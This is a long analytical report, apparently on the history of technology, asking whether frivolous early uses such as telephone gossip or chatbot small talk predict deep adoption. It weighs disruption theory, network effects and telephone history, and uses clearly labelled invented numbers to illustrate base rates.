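# Do trivial early uses of a technology predict how deeply it will be adopted?

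## What the question means and how it can be tested

Many of the first users of a new technology use it for talk, games, flirting or idle curiosity, and observers often judge the technology by those uses. In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed calls and classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*. Hospitals and governments later could hardly run without the telephone. Other technologies first used for amusement were never adopted as deeply, and the same amusement can fail in one product and succeed in another. In *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*, the technology investor Chris Dixon gives the example of short videos. Twitter closed its video app Vine in 2017, and a year later TikTok took off in the United States with the same kind of clip.

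Chatter came before a public utility in one case and before a shutdown in another. What, if anything, can an observer infer from such chatter? The same question now arises with chatbots, programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Many people use them for jokes, company and made-up stories, and some critics dismiss them for that reason.

### Who decides that a use is trivial

In this report, a use is trivial if observers at the time called it frivolous, regardless of how much its users valued it.

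Whether a use of a technology looks trivial depends on who is judging, as a dispute about Twitter shows. In 2009 the firm Pear Analytics sorted a batch of tweets into categories. It classed 40.55 percent as "pointless babble", 37.55 percent as conversation and 3.6 percent as news, with the rest split among self-promotion, spam and messages worth passing along. The social media researcher danah boyd objected in a reply carried by the technology site Vator. She invited readers to record everything they said for a day and have an analytics firm sort it, and guessed they would be lucky if only 40 percent was classed as babble. She argued that most everyday talk is phatic, meaning that it keeps up a relationship and conveys little information, as "hi" and "thank you" do. Such talk is useful to the friend it is meant for, though a stranger gets nothing from it. Scientific American's *Phatic Posts*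 likewise argues that Pear's category describes how the messages look to people outside the sender's circle.

The share of tweets counted as trivial depends heavily on what the judge considers trivial. Someone who thinks online conversation is also a waste of time could add Pear's two largest categories and call 78 percent of the same tweets trivial, while boyd would call hardly any of them that.

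The same difficulty arises with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and with roleplay, interactive fiction in which the chatbot plays a character. A conversation that looks like small talk to someone reading the transcript may have mattered to a user who was having a bad night.

The label "trivial" has to come from people who spoke before the outcome was known, because a historian who already knows that the telephone succeeded can easily conclude that gossip was important all along. It also helps to note who applied the label. Techdirt's *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (2010) recommends asking about their motives, since an established company may have its own reasons to dismiss a newcomer.

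People who call a technology a "toy" often mean both that it works badly and that people do silly things with it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, describes early aircraft, cars and personal computers as expensive, unfinished and good only for trivial things, while Dixon mostly has in mind products that perform too poorly for existing customers. But a technology can have one problem without the other. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew about 200 metres, a shortcoming that engineers could work on, whereas a telephone line used for gossip may be working perfectly. This report's question is about trivial uses, so a history of crude machines that improved is weaker evidence than it first appears.

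### Spread and depth

"Adoption" can also mean either spread or depth. Spread is the share of people or households that use a technology at all. Researchers who study new products often look for the takeoff, the first sharp rise in sales after a slow start, which also concerns spread. Depth is how much, and for how many purposes, users rely on the technology. A technology can spread widely without being adopted deeply. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, has about 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure alone does not show how much those people would miss it.

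Much of the available data measures how widely a technology has spread. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, relies on a 2024 survey that asked workers whether they used AI at work. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, their answers have a correlation of 0.86 with a separate count of the enterprises that use AI, so the survey question looks like a decent measure of who uses AI. It doesn't measure how often they use it or how far they have built it into their work.

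Depth has three parts, and each needs its own yardstick.

Intensity is how often or how long each user uses the technology, measured for example in messages per day or minutes per week. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) measures both spread and intensity in one dataset of home browsing records. For spread, it records when a household first used ChatGPT and does not require continued use, because members might have moved to a phone app or a rival chatbot. For intensity, it counts the seconds the household spent on the ChatGPT website. A household that visited once therefore counts the same on the first measure as one that returned every evening, though the two differ greatly on the second.

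Breadth is the number of different tasks for which people use the technology. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT inside companies, found that the most common uses were writing, communication and summarising information, and that research, planning, data analysis, legal work and finance were also common. That breadth is considerable, but intensity varied a good deal in the same companies, so a firm may use the tool for many tasks without each worker using it heavily.

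To see either measure change, researchers follow a cohort, meaning a group of users who signed up in the same period. OpenAI did this with a 0.1 percent sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and the start of May 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users sent about 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried about twice as many distinct tasks. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by Sarah Friar of OpenAI (2026), gives the same figures relative to users' first month. The rise in messages is more informative, because the total number of tasks someone has ever tried can only go up, and it includes tasks they tried once and never repeated. The number of distinct tasks in a given month would be a better measure of breadth. Cohort averages should also count people who quit as zero, because excluding them can raise the average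 even when nobody who stays has changed their habits.

Dependence on a technology is how much worse off people or institutions are without it, even after they have tried substitutes. If ChatGPT goes down for an afternoon and its users switch to another company's chatbot, they may lose almost nothing. That would show that they don't depend on ChatGPT, though they may still depend heavily on chatbots. A usable measure of dependence would be the fall in finished work or reported wellbeing that remains once people have settled on the next best option. Another would be how much money they would want in return for giving up the technology.

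The three parts need not rise together. A popular video game can take up hours a day, yet serve one purpose and cause its players only mild annoyance when the server fails. Most people call an emergency number a few times in their lives, if ever, but would be in serious trouble without it. Chatter easily adds to intensity, so heavy use is the least surprising thing that trivial use could lead to, and it is weak evidence of the other two parts.

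### Four claims that sound like one

People who argue about trivial beginnings tend to slide between four different claims.

1. Trivial use is no evidence against later depth. Learning that people gossip on a new device should not lower anyone's estimate of how deep its adoption will go. (The neutral claim.)
2. Trivial use is evidence for later depth. Learning about the gossip should raise the estimate. (The predictive claim.)
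3. Trivial use helps to cause later depth. Without the gossip, adoption would have ended up shallower. (The causal claim.)
4. People who dismiss a technology as frivolous systematically underestimate it. Across many technologies, adoption runs deeper than they expected, and their errors do not cancel out. (The underestimation claim.)

The neutral and predictive claims both compare P(deep | trivial), the share of technologies with trivial early uses that later reach deep adoption, with P(deep | not trivial), the share among all other technologies. Under the neutral claim, the first share is at least as large as the second, and under the predictive claim it is larger. Both comparisons need a base rate, the share of all comparable technologies that reached deep adoption, which depends on which technologies someone counts as comparable and where they draw the line for "deep".

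Some invented numbers help. Suppose 1,000 new technologies appear and 50 reach deep adoption, a base rate of 5 percent. Suppose also that critics called 400 of the 1,000 frivolous. The 50 successes could fall in any of these ways, among others:

| Successes among the 400 "frivolous" technologies | Success rate of those 400 | Success rate of the other 600 | What trivial use indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
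| 14 | 3.5% | 6% | A bad sign |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | Nothing either way |
| 32 | 8% | 3% | A good sign |

Every row has at least 14 technologies that critics laughed at and that went on to triumph. A book about those successes would read the same whichever row was true. Drawing a rule from successes while leaving out the failures that looked the same is called survivorship bias. Evans compares the Wright brothers' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, which carried its wearer through the air for 21 seconds. Both were impractical toys, but only the aeroplane appears in lists of visionary inventions.

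Evans concludes that "that looks like a toy" and "people always say that" are equally worthless as predictions, which is the view in the middle row. His pairs of examples show that looking like a toy does not guarantee success, which Dixon concedes. But they cannot show that the two success rates are equal, because that requires a count of the failures.

The underestimation claim can be true even where frivolity is a bad sign. A critic who gave each of the 400 technologies a 1 percent chance was too pessimistic in every row of the table, including the row where frivolity was a bad sign, whereas a critic who said each one would probably come to nothing was right at least 92 times in 100. Both critics dismissed the technologies, so testing the claim requires a record of how confident each critic was. Even if critics were too pessimistic, frivolity may not be the reason, since forecasters might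 underrate new technologies of all kinds. The fair comparison is with people who doubted a technology on other grounds, such as its cost.

### Predicting and causing

The causal claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a cause of deep adoption may not be a good predictor of it, and a good predictor may not be a cause. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2011) criticizes researchers in many fields for assuming that a model that explains well must also predict well. Suppose that cheap, easy devices attract both trivial and serious users. Trivial use would then predict deep adoption because both result from the low price, and banning trivial use would not change how deeply the devices were adopted. Or suppose that gossip does increase adoption but is most common on weak products whose makers have found no better selling point. Trivial use would then help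 cause deep adoption and still be associated with failure on average, much as patients who take a strong medicine may be sicker than those who do not.

Trivial early use could cause deeper adoption through a network effect, which means that a product becomes more useful to each user as others join. Ten telephone subscribers can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Once a family gets a line to gossip, the doctor can ring them too. A chatbot does not obviously work like this, since it answers just as well whether or not the neighbours have an account. Revenue might also link trivial use to deeper adoption. Friar writes that revenue from growing use pays for the research behind the next models, and advertising lets OpenAI earn something even from people who never subscribe. But that is a company's account of its own strategy, and it would hold for any heavy use, frivolous or not.

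### Which evidence bears on which claim

Theory can suggest how trivial uses such as gossip would deepen adoption, or why they would not, so it bears mostly on the causal claim, but it cannot provide numerical estimates. Case histories can show whether gossip brought in the users or revenue that later uses needed. A single deeply adopted technology with trivial origins also refutes the view that trivial origins rule out deep adoption, but successes alone cannot show how often trivial origins lead to it. Statistical comparisons across many products can show this if the data include failures, and they are the most direct test of the neutral and predictive claims.

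Usage records show how intensively and broadly people use a technology, and records that follow the same people over time can show whether those who began with jokes moved on to other tasks. Surveys add people's reasons. Randomised trials can test cause and effect, but only for individuals over weeks, while the causal claim concerns whole societies over decades. People's responses to outages, bans and price rises come closest to measuring dependence. Testing the underestimation claim requires forecasts written down before the outcome, including those of sceptics who turned out to be right, since these are rarely quoted.

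## Theory: reasons to expect a link and reasons to doubt it

The best-known argument for taking toys seriously comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied why well-run companies lose their markets to small newcomers. He began with the makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. Established firms usually kept their lead when a new drive improved on what their customers already valued, such as storage capacity, but usually lost it when the new drive was worse by that standard and had some other merit, such as being small and light. Christensen called the first kind of product a sustaining innovation and the second a disruptive innovation.

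Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, describe disruption as a process. An established company keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers until it does more than many other customers need. A newcomer offers those other customers something simpler and often cheaper, or sells to people who had bought nothing before. The established company lets them go because it earns more from its demanding customers. The newcomer then improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough and switch.

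The neglected customers often have modest purposes. Xerox sold expensive copiers to large corporations, while school librarians and organisers of bowling leagues made do with carbon paper until personal copiers arrived in the late 1970s. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in the 1950s, the American manufacturer RCA put transistors into the markets it already served with vacuum tubes, while Sony put them into radios for teenagers. Sony later used transistors in televisions and eventually disrupted RCA.

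### Dixon's test

Chris Dixon applied this theory to products that look like toys in *The next big thing will start out looking like a toy* (2010), whose full text is in Mediaite's *When Toys Disrupt*. He argues that established companies dismiss new products because those products "undershoot" what users need. But technology tends to improve faster than needs grow, so some of the dismissed products catch up. He thinks the features designers add are a fairly weak source of improvement, and that cheaper chips, faster connections and smarter phones are much stronger ones. A product that can use these advances gets better even if its own maker does little.

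Dixon predicts which toys will change by treating each product as a process and asking what is improving it. Social software is a special case because its users do most of the improving. Anyone who judged Wikipedia by its contents in 2001 would have called it a toy, but its design let good edits outpace vandalism year after year. In a later version of the argument, Dixon adds that the improvement must compound and that the product should conflict with how established companies make money. A newcomer gains little by building a phone with a better battery, for example, because Apple will gladly build one too. He also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose importance few people doubt, and applies the toy argument to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

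Whether a toy catches up with its users' needs depends on how fast its performance and those needs grow. Suppose a device does a tenth of what its users need, and its performance doubles every two years. If needs grow 10 percent a year, the device catches up in about nine years. If needs grow 30 percent a year, it takes about 27 years, and if they grow as fast as the performance, it never catches up.

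Customers' needs often grow. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* examines 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had presented as disruptions. The researchers consulted at least one expert on each case and did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. In 60 cases, the experts thought established companies had not exceeded customers' needs and were unlikely to. For instance, office networks became much faster, and customers found ways to use the extra speed. Only seven cases had all four elements the researchers took from the theory. Old technologies can also improve faster than new ones. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace radiation imaging, but better scanners confined ultrasound to special uses such as prenatal care.

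The theory has done better in tests where people predicted outcomes they did not know, though these tests are small. Christensen and colleagues report that predictions published in 2004 fitted later events in four of six industries. In another test, Raynor gave business students disguised plans for ventures that Intel had funded and asked them to pick the survivors, which made up about 10 percent. The students improved by a statistically significant margin after a short lesson in the theory. However, survival is a much lower bar than deep adoption, and Raynor had a stake in the theory he was testing.

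The theory applies only indirectly to trivial uses such as gossip or games. The likeliest connection is that people first try a crude product where failure does little harm, and such uses tend to look frivolous. An observer who sees them learns that the product is still crude, but not whether it will improve.

### How trivial use could deepen adoption

There are more direct routes from trivial use to depth, and each works only under certain conditions.

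The simplest reason to expect a link is that trivial uses bring in money. A telephone network costs much the same to build whether it carries share prices or gossip, so each extra paying caller helps to cover the fixed cost. In *Content is Not King*, Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, argues that idle chat by mail and telephone brought in revenue and helped both technologies to spread, which made them more useful for commerce. The benefit can also go to a different technology. Evans credits video games with much of the development of graphics chips, which now power machine learning. This did not lead to deep adoption of games themselves. Chatter also helps financially only if it brings in more than it costs. Every chatbot answer uses computing time, so free chatter is an expense until subscriptions or advertising cover it.

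Trivial users can also make a network worth joining for others. The strength of this effect depends on how the network's value grows with membership. Under a popular rule called Metcalfe's law, the value is proportional to n², where n is the number of members, because every possible pair counts equally. Odlyzko and Tilly think this is too generous, because most people care about only a few of the others, and propose n log n. Going from 1,000 members to 2,000 multiplies the value by 4 under Metcalfe's law but by only about 2.2 under theirs, which is a gain of about 10 percent for each existing member. So trivial users do help later serious users, but less than enthusiasts for network effects usually assume.

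Play can also teach skills. Programmers wrote the video game Spacewar! for an early computer in 1961. In Smithsonian Magazine's *If Necessity Is the Mother of Invention, Then Play Is Its Father*, the popular historian Steven Johnson argues that the game introduced conventions on which much of the software that followed relied, including an on-screen figure that represents the user and a hand-held device to move it. Dixon notes in *A few common ways new technologies can be misunderstood* that early personal computers mostly served enthusiasts who wrote games and tinkered, and that some of them later developed the word processor and the spreadsheet. In both cases the people who learned were making things. Someone who only plays a finished game learns much less that transfers to other work, so this mechanism should be strongest where users can modify the technology or at least give it varied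 instructions.

Habit depends a good deal on price. If people must decide each time whether a call is worth the money, they save the telephone for important matters. A flat monthly fee removes that decision. *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) reports that in 1997 Americans, most of whom paid nothing extra for a local call, spent 36.9 minutes a day on the phone, against 12.7 in Britain. Telephone revenues were a similar share of national income in both countries (2.86 percent in the United States and 2.51 percent in Britain). Countries differ in many other ways, so the fee cannot explain the whole gap. It is also uncertain whether habit leads to depth. A person who reaches for a device without thinking may well try it when a serious need comes up, or may go on using it for the same single purpose, with high intensity but little breadth.

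Finally, trivial use can reveal uses that nobody planned. Thomas Edison expected people to record sermons on the phonograph, but they preferred music. When mistakes don't matter, many people try many things and may find useful ones. This only happens if the technology is general enough to have undiscovered uses and somebody notices them. A radio that plays only one station, for example, won't lead to new uses, however many people enjoy it.

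### Johnson on play

Johnson's book *Wonderland* makes the broadest case that play comes before serious use. He told Smithsonian that seemingly frivolous pastimes had led to a "disproportionate number" of world-changing ideas and breakthroughs. His best example starts with music boxes, whose owners could change the tune by swapping the cylinder. For centuries this was the main use of the idea that one machine could follow different instructions. In the eighteenth century Jacques de Vaucanson tried and failed to weave patterned cloth using such cylinders. Joseph-Marie Jacquard built on his work and controlled a loom with punched cards, which Charles Babbage then adopted for his design of a programmable computer.

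Girolamo Cardano, an Italian mathematician and gambler, worked out the odds of dice games some 500 years ago, and insurers later used the mathematics of probability. In *The creative work of play* (Rogers), an interview for the Centre for London, Johnson reverses the usual story of the Industrial Revolution. He says London shoppers fell in love with soft, colourful Indian cotton, and inventors then looked for ways to make cotton cloth in Britain. He adds that play can have terrible results, since the cotton industry came to rely on slavery.

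Nobody came to depend on the music box, but an idea passed from it to the loom and then to the computer. Johnson's history therefore supports the claim that societies gain from play, but it gives little help in forecasting whether a particular gadget will become indispensable. Coffee houses are a more relevant example, because the same place that critics had dismissed acquired a serious use. Charles II tried to suppress them as places of idleness, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London grew out of one.

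"Disproportionate" is also a claim about rates, so to support it Johnson would have to compare the share of pastimes that led to something important with the share of serious projects that did. In an admiring review, *When Play Drives Progress*, Postrel (2017) points out that he never tries to explain why some kinds of play lead to bigger things while others are just fun. She adds that he does not separate playful production from playful consumption, a difference that matters greatly for the skills people acquire.

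Johnson made one forecast. During the 2016 craze for Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around catching imaginary creatures, he suspected that in ten years everyone would wear goggles that overlay information on the street, and would remember that it had started with a game. Ten years later, such goggles are far from universal.

### Talk, entertainment and the order of uses

Odlyzko thinks decision-makers have long overrated content and underrated ordinary contact between people. By "content" he means work that professionals prepare for large audiences, such as films, newspapers and sports broadcasts. In 1832, he notes, newspapers made up as much as 95 percent of the weight of the American mail but brought in no more than 15 percent of the revenue. Letters brought in the rest. He found the same imbalance in modern prices. In *Content is not king*, the slides of a later talk, he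 puts the price of a megabyte at $0.0001 on cable television and $3,000 in text messages. Text messages are so small that people paid far less than $3,000 to chat, but the comparison shows that the volume of traffic reveals little about its value.

Odlyzko's spending figures are less one-sided than his slogan. The American telephone industry took in $256 billion in 1997 and the film industry $63 billion, but businesses paid about two thirds of the telephone money. Households spent $85 billion on telephone service and $134 billion on content. Odlyzko replies that much of the content money goes to actors and writers, which leaves less to pay for networks. This is a good answer to his own question of who will finance the internet, but it does not show that households valued a chat more than a film.

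Odlyzko's argument gives a reason to distinguish between gossip and games, which critics dismiss alike as trivial. If he is right, gossip is the better sign of deep adoption, because it connects people who will then pay to stay connected. He points to America Online, which began as a network for games and prospered once it offered email and chat. Chatbots are hard to classify this way, because a conversation with one resembles a phone call but doesn't connect the user to another person, and Odlyzko's evidence concerns what people pay to reach one another.

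He also gives a reason to doubt that trivial use usually comes first. In his slides, government use of communication services typically came first, then business use, then social use. Falling prices explain much of this order, because people are unlikely to send trivial messages when postage is expensive. In England in 1834, people received about five letters a year each, and the average postage equalled about two hours' wages. In the United States in 1994, people received about two pieces of mail a day each, and each piece cost less than two minutes' wages.

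On this account, chatter appears late, when a service that offices already rely on becomes cheap enough for everyone. The 1909 survey that found so much idle gossip on the telephone came more than thirty years after the telephone's invention. The gossip may therefore not have been an early sign of deep adoption, since serious users were there first.

Odlyzko nonetheless thinks social traffic matters for later adoption. He says a key failing of the telegraph was that people everywhere never came to rely on it without thinking, and that it was too cumbersome and expensive to attract the "useless" social messages that helped the mail and the telephone grow. But the high price could have kept out both social messages and ordinary households, in which case the lack of social messages was a result of the price and not the reason adoption stayed limited. Supporting the causal claim would take a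 case in which social messages themselves changed the outcome.

The order he describes is also typical of costly networks that governments or companies built first. Personal computers spread in the opposite order, from hobbyists to offices. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free, so people could start using it for jokes and office work in the same week, and neither order fits well.

### Evans's demand for a theory

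Benedict Evans gives no weight to either "it looks like a toy" or "people always say that", because neither remark addresses whether anything will change. Someone who calls a product a toy assumes that the product, or people's behaviour, will stay as it is. Evans wants a theory of why the product will or won't get better, and why people will or won't change their behaviour.

Evans's comparison of the Wright brothers' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt shows how a theory can separate a technology that will improve from one that won't. The aeroplane was a breakthrough in principle. Engineers could build bigger engines and use stronger materials, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes, more than anyone can carry on their back. Adding fuel also adds weight,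 which takes still more fuel to lift. Evans stresses that engineers could do this calculation in 1962, so the judgement doesn't rely on hindsight.

Whether a technology has a path to the mass market can change with time. Car phones existed in the late 1940s, but nobody knew how to shrink the equipment or fit millions of calls into the available radio spectrum. By the late 1970s engineers had computer chips and the theory of cellular networks, which gave the same kind of product a path to the mass market. Sometimes the path ends early, as Evans suspected in 2020 had happened with self-driving cars.

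This method is better than a slogan, but it can fail. In his 2017 essay, Evans judged that voice interfaces had no path to becoming a general way to use computers. Software could turn speech into a query, but no system could answer every question a person might ask, and he thought that would require general AI, at best a few decades away. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, and people now ask chatbots open-ended questions aloud. Evans had said that a missing piece sometimes turns up unexpectedly. His example was the inventor Hiram Maxim, who had every part of a flying machine working except the engine until the internal combustion engine came along. Nobody can plan for such an event, so the lack of a visible path is weaker evidence than it seems from the Rocket Belt example.

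It is harder to work out whether people will want a product than whether it can work. Evans advises looking at the capability and ignoring the first applications. A critic who argued about whether people wanted recorded sermons would have missed the importance of recorded sound, and a critic who dismisses chatbots because people ask them for limericks is likewise judging an application rather than the capability. This supports the neutral claim that trivial early use is no evidence against deep adoption later.

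But Evans's advice leaves out the evidence of demand that use can provide, which is different from evidence that somebody once laughed at the product. People who return to a product every day, with no employer telling them to, have shown that they want it for something, whatever a critic thinks of the purpose.

### How much a sign can tell

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between the two signs. Suppose 10 of 100 technologies eventually reach deep adoption, and critics described 80 percent of those 10 as toys, along with 60 percent of the other 90. That makes 62 toys, 8 from the first group and 54 from the second. The chance that a toy becomes deeply adopted is therefore 8 in 62, or about 13 percent, compared with 10 percent for all 100 technologies.

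Now suppose the sign is heavy, lasting use, and that 70 percent of the successes show it early, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

| Sign | Successes with the sign (of 10) | Others with the sign (of 90) | Chance of depth with the sign | Chance of depth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics called it a toy | 8 | 54 | 8 in 62, about 13% | 2 in 38, about 5% |
| Heavy, lasting use | 7 | 9 | 7 in 16, about 44% | 3 in 84, about 4% |

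A sign's predictive value depends on how much more common it is among the successes than among the rest. This ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the toy label and 70/10, or 7, for heavy use. Multiplying the starting odds of success by the ratio gives the updated odds. Heavy use therefore raises the odds from 1:9 to 7:9, which is a chance of 7 in 16, or about 44 percent. Evans's view that the toy label predicts nothing implies a ratio of exactly 1. With these invented numbers he would be slightly wrong but right in practice, since a rise from 10 to 13 percent would seldom change anyone's decision. If the two signs were independent within each group, a technology with both would have a chance of about 51 percent, so the toy label adds little even on top of heavy use.

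The overall share of technologies that become deeply adopted matters as much as the evidence from early use. If that share is only 1 in 100, the same heavy early use raises a technology's chance of deep adoption to just under 7 percent. An observer who sees strong early use and forgets how rare deep adoption is will greatly overestimate that chance.

This comparison unfairly favors heavy use. Intensity is one of the three parts of depth, so early heavy use may predict later depth partly because the two measures overlap. A fair test would measure use in the first year or two, then breadth and dependence a decade later. It would also need to include products that people used heavily for a while and then dropped. The invented 10 percent represents these products, and the whole result depends on how many there were.

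## Case history: the telephone

Households gossiped on the telephone while companies and critics disapproved, and a few generations later hardly anyone could manage without it. People often cite this history to defend a technology against the charge of frivolity. But the gossip came later than they usually assume, and some households that enjoyed it gave up their telephones anyway.

### A talking telegraph

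Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in March 1876. The lines crackled, the batteries leaked acid, and businesses could already send urgent messages by telegram. Some telegraph men dismissed the telephone, and the people who sold it mostly presented it as a better telegraph. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who wrote the social history *America Calling*, traced this attitude through decades of American telephone advertising. In *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), the French version of his article "Touch Someone", he argues that the promoters expected people to use the telephone exactly as they used the telegraph, and never meant it for gossip.

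The first telephone customers, according to Smithsonian magazine, included physicians and drugstores that bought telephones to handle orders, and business owners who installed one at home so that others could reach them quickly. Salesmen then turned to household errands. A 1904 sales handbook, quoted in the Small Home Gazette (2019), advertised the telephone as a way to shop in all weather, order dinner, reserve tickets, call the carriage and invite guests. Inviting guests was a social use, but the handbook treated it as another errand. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Call of the Future*, which follows Fischer, also puts commercial business before household business.

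The companies did make some provision for social use. Odlyzko quotes the terms that the Bell Telephone Association offered in 1877, when there were no exchanges and a pair of telephones linked two buildings. A pair cost $20 a year "for social purposes" and $40 for business. He thinks the company charged businesses more because it expected them to value the service more. But as exchanges grew, the cost of serving each subscriber grew too. In 1900 basic service in New York cost about $20 a month, roughly half of an average household's income, so few families could afford to try using the telephone to chat.

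Subscribers who chatted met with disapproval. Fischer told WNYC Studios that for about half a century the companies printed notices in their directories telling people to keep calls short and practical. One early critic complained of "twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. The companies worried about capacity as well as dignity, and they could be just as strict about serious calls. In Leicester, England, in 1889, postal officials reprimanded a subscriber for telephoning the fire brigade about a fire on someone else's property, because his contract limited him to his own affairs. After local protests, the postmaster-general agreed to allow calls about fires and riots.

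### What one manager heard in 1909

By 1900 the United States had more than a million telephones, and chatting soon became common enough to worry the people who ran the exchanges, the offices where operators connected a district's lines. According to Fischer's "Touch Someone", a manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of calls at one residential exchange in 1909 and classed 30 percent of them as idle gossip. Orders to shops and other businesses made up 20 percent, calls from subscribers' homes to their own businesses another 20 percent, and social invitations 15 percent. Gossip was the largest single category, though practical calls together outnumbered it.

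The survey covered one residential exchange in one city. It would have included few calls between offices, which were the telephone's original business, so gossip's share of all traffic was probably well below 30 percent. The manager also wanted less chatter, which gave him a reason to report a lot of it. He alone decided which conversations were idle, and a second listener might have classified some of them as invitations. He also claimed that other cities had similar rates, but there is only his word for this.

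Smithsonian magazine gives 7.5 minutes as the average length of a gossip call. At 30 percent of calls, gossip took up about 62 percent of the talking time if the other calls averaged two minutes, and about 45 percent if they averaged four. A line in use for gossip couldn't carry other calls, so a manager had reason to care about those minutes even if he had no opinion about the conversation.

In The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907*, a telephone operator recalls the calls she heard. Couples argued over who should have ordered the steak, young people joked and arranged to meet between six and seven, and newspaper reporters rang in with strange tales until two in the morning. She did not count the calls, but her account shows that the same exchange carried flirtation and news on the same night.

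Much of the "gossip" was women's talk, and the people who labelled it were mostly men who wanted the line kept free for financial or domestic reasons. In the abstract of "Gender and the Residential Telephone", reprinted in Moazedi (2020), Fischer writes that the industry sold the telephone for business and then for housework, and that women "appropriated" it for social and personal ends. A woman who spent most of the day at home could make a call instead of a visit, without having to dress for it. The Seattle manager's categories did not account for this benefit, which the historian Michèle Martin described to Smithsonian magazine as liberating in some ways.

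### How the industry came round

Some advertisements promoted sociable calls quite early. In 1911 a California company called its service "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife" because it relieved the monotony of her life. A Bell advertisement of 1921 described a family that caught up on gossip by telephone every Thursday night, and a Bell sales manual of 1931 recommended calls to keep up friendships between visits. The University of Houston radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity mentions another slogan, "Your voice is you!", aimed at long-distance customers.

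Fischer dates the change of policy at AT&T, the company that controlled the Bell system, to the 1920s and gives two reasons for it. First, Americans were buying cars much faster than they were subscribing to telephones, and they then used cars mostly for leisure, which suggested that selling leisure could be profitable. Second, AT&T replaced managers who had come from the telegraph with ones from fields such as marketing and journalism. One of the new managers told a private conference that suppressing social calls had been a mistake, like carmakers telling customers not to drive on Sundays. A *Book Review* of *America Calling* also stresses the competition from cars. AT&T promoted sociable use harder in the 1930s, after the Depression had cost it subscribers.

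The companies' earlier hostility made financial sense where households paid a fixed monthly fee for local calls, because a longer chat brought in no extra money and kept others off the line. Two companies outside the Bell system, one in Indiana and one in Oregon, asked their state regulators for permission to add a charge for each call because, they said, women's gossip was hurting their business. Crowds attended the Indiana hearing, where many subscribers testified that they did not mind women talking as long as they liked, and the commission decided that it could do nothing. Oregon's commission also refused the charge, though it denounced the gossiping.

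Under a fixed fee, gossip increases a phone company's revenue only when it persuades another household to subscribe or stops one from cancelling. AT&T's new managers were betting on new subscribers, while the Seattle manager was looking at the load from existing ones. Both could have been right, since the same call could help attract a subscriber and add to the load.

Historians disagree about how much callers shaped the use of the telephone. Fischer holds that consumers alone made it a sociable instrument, against the industry's resistance. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper on American telephone talk between 1880 and 1920, emphasises the industry's success. Many people ignored the industry's rules, but by the 1920s advertising, printed instructions and corrections from operators had taught most Americans to answer promptly, follow a script and talk efficiently. The two accounts conflict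 less than they seem to, because the paper is mainly about how people spoke and Fischer is mainly about why they called. A family could answer promptly and still chat about the neighbours for ten minutes. Fischer's "alone" is too strong, though, because people's ability to chat also depended on the price of a line.

### Cheaper lines and flat fees

*Telephomania* (John, 2005) traces the origins of the mass telephone to city politics and city companies. The historian Richard John took his title from a telephone manager's word for public protest against the companies, not a craze for talking. Gardiner Hubbard, a founder of the Bell business, warned his colleagues in 1884 that their rates were too high, and in 1888 that the press coverage of a court victory showed "how unpopular we are". According to John, managers, subscribers and city governments together built the big urban systems, and in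 the years up to 1907 the telephone's spread to a mass public went furthest in centres such as New York. He credits this partly to changes made before Bell's patents expired in 1894, a period that earlier historians had mostly treated as stagnant.

John gives gossip no particular role in his explanation of the telephone's spread. He concentrates on the problems of getting permission to run wires, laws on rates, routing calls and connecting one company's network to another's. A historian who studies companies and councils will see little of what callers said to each other, so the absence of gossip from his account does not show whether it was important. But the account does show that historians can explain much of the telephone's spread without it.

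Pricing affects both spread and intensity, and it can push them in opposite directions. Suppose one company charges $6 a month for unlimited calls, and another charges $2 a month plus 5 cents a call. A household that makes 20 calls a month pays $3 under the second plan and might not subscribe under the first. A household that makes 150 calls pays $9.50 under the second plan and prefers the first. Flat fees attract heavy users and encourage them to call more, while per-call charges make a telephone affordable for occasional users. Investigators in New York concluded in 1905 that unlimited service was unfair to small users and held back the expansion of the telephone.

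American customers mostly wanted flat fees. When the Bell company in Rochester, New York, introduced charges per call in November 1886, almost all its customers gave up their telephones until the company restored flat fees in May 1888. Odlyzko tells the story as evidence of how much people dislike paying by the call. It is also evidence that early subscribers, who were mostly businesses and rich households, did not yet depend heavily on the telephone, since nearly all of those in Rochester did without it for eighteen months. Flat fees spread further after the patents expired, because independent companies used them to win customers and Bell had to respond. Bell had a larger share of its customers on flat fees where the independents were stronger.

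The amount of calling differed among rich countries in 1997, not only between the United States and Britain. The last column below divides spending by use to show the cost of a minute relative to average income, with the United States as 1.

| Country | Minutes of calls per person per day | Telephone revenue as a share of GDP | Relative cost of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.9 | 2.86% | 1.0 |
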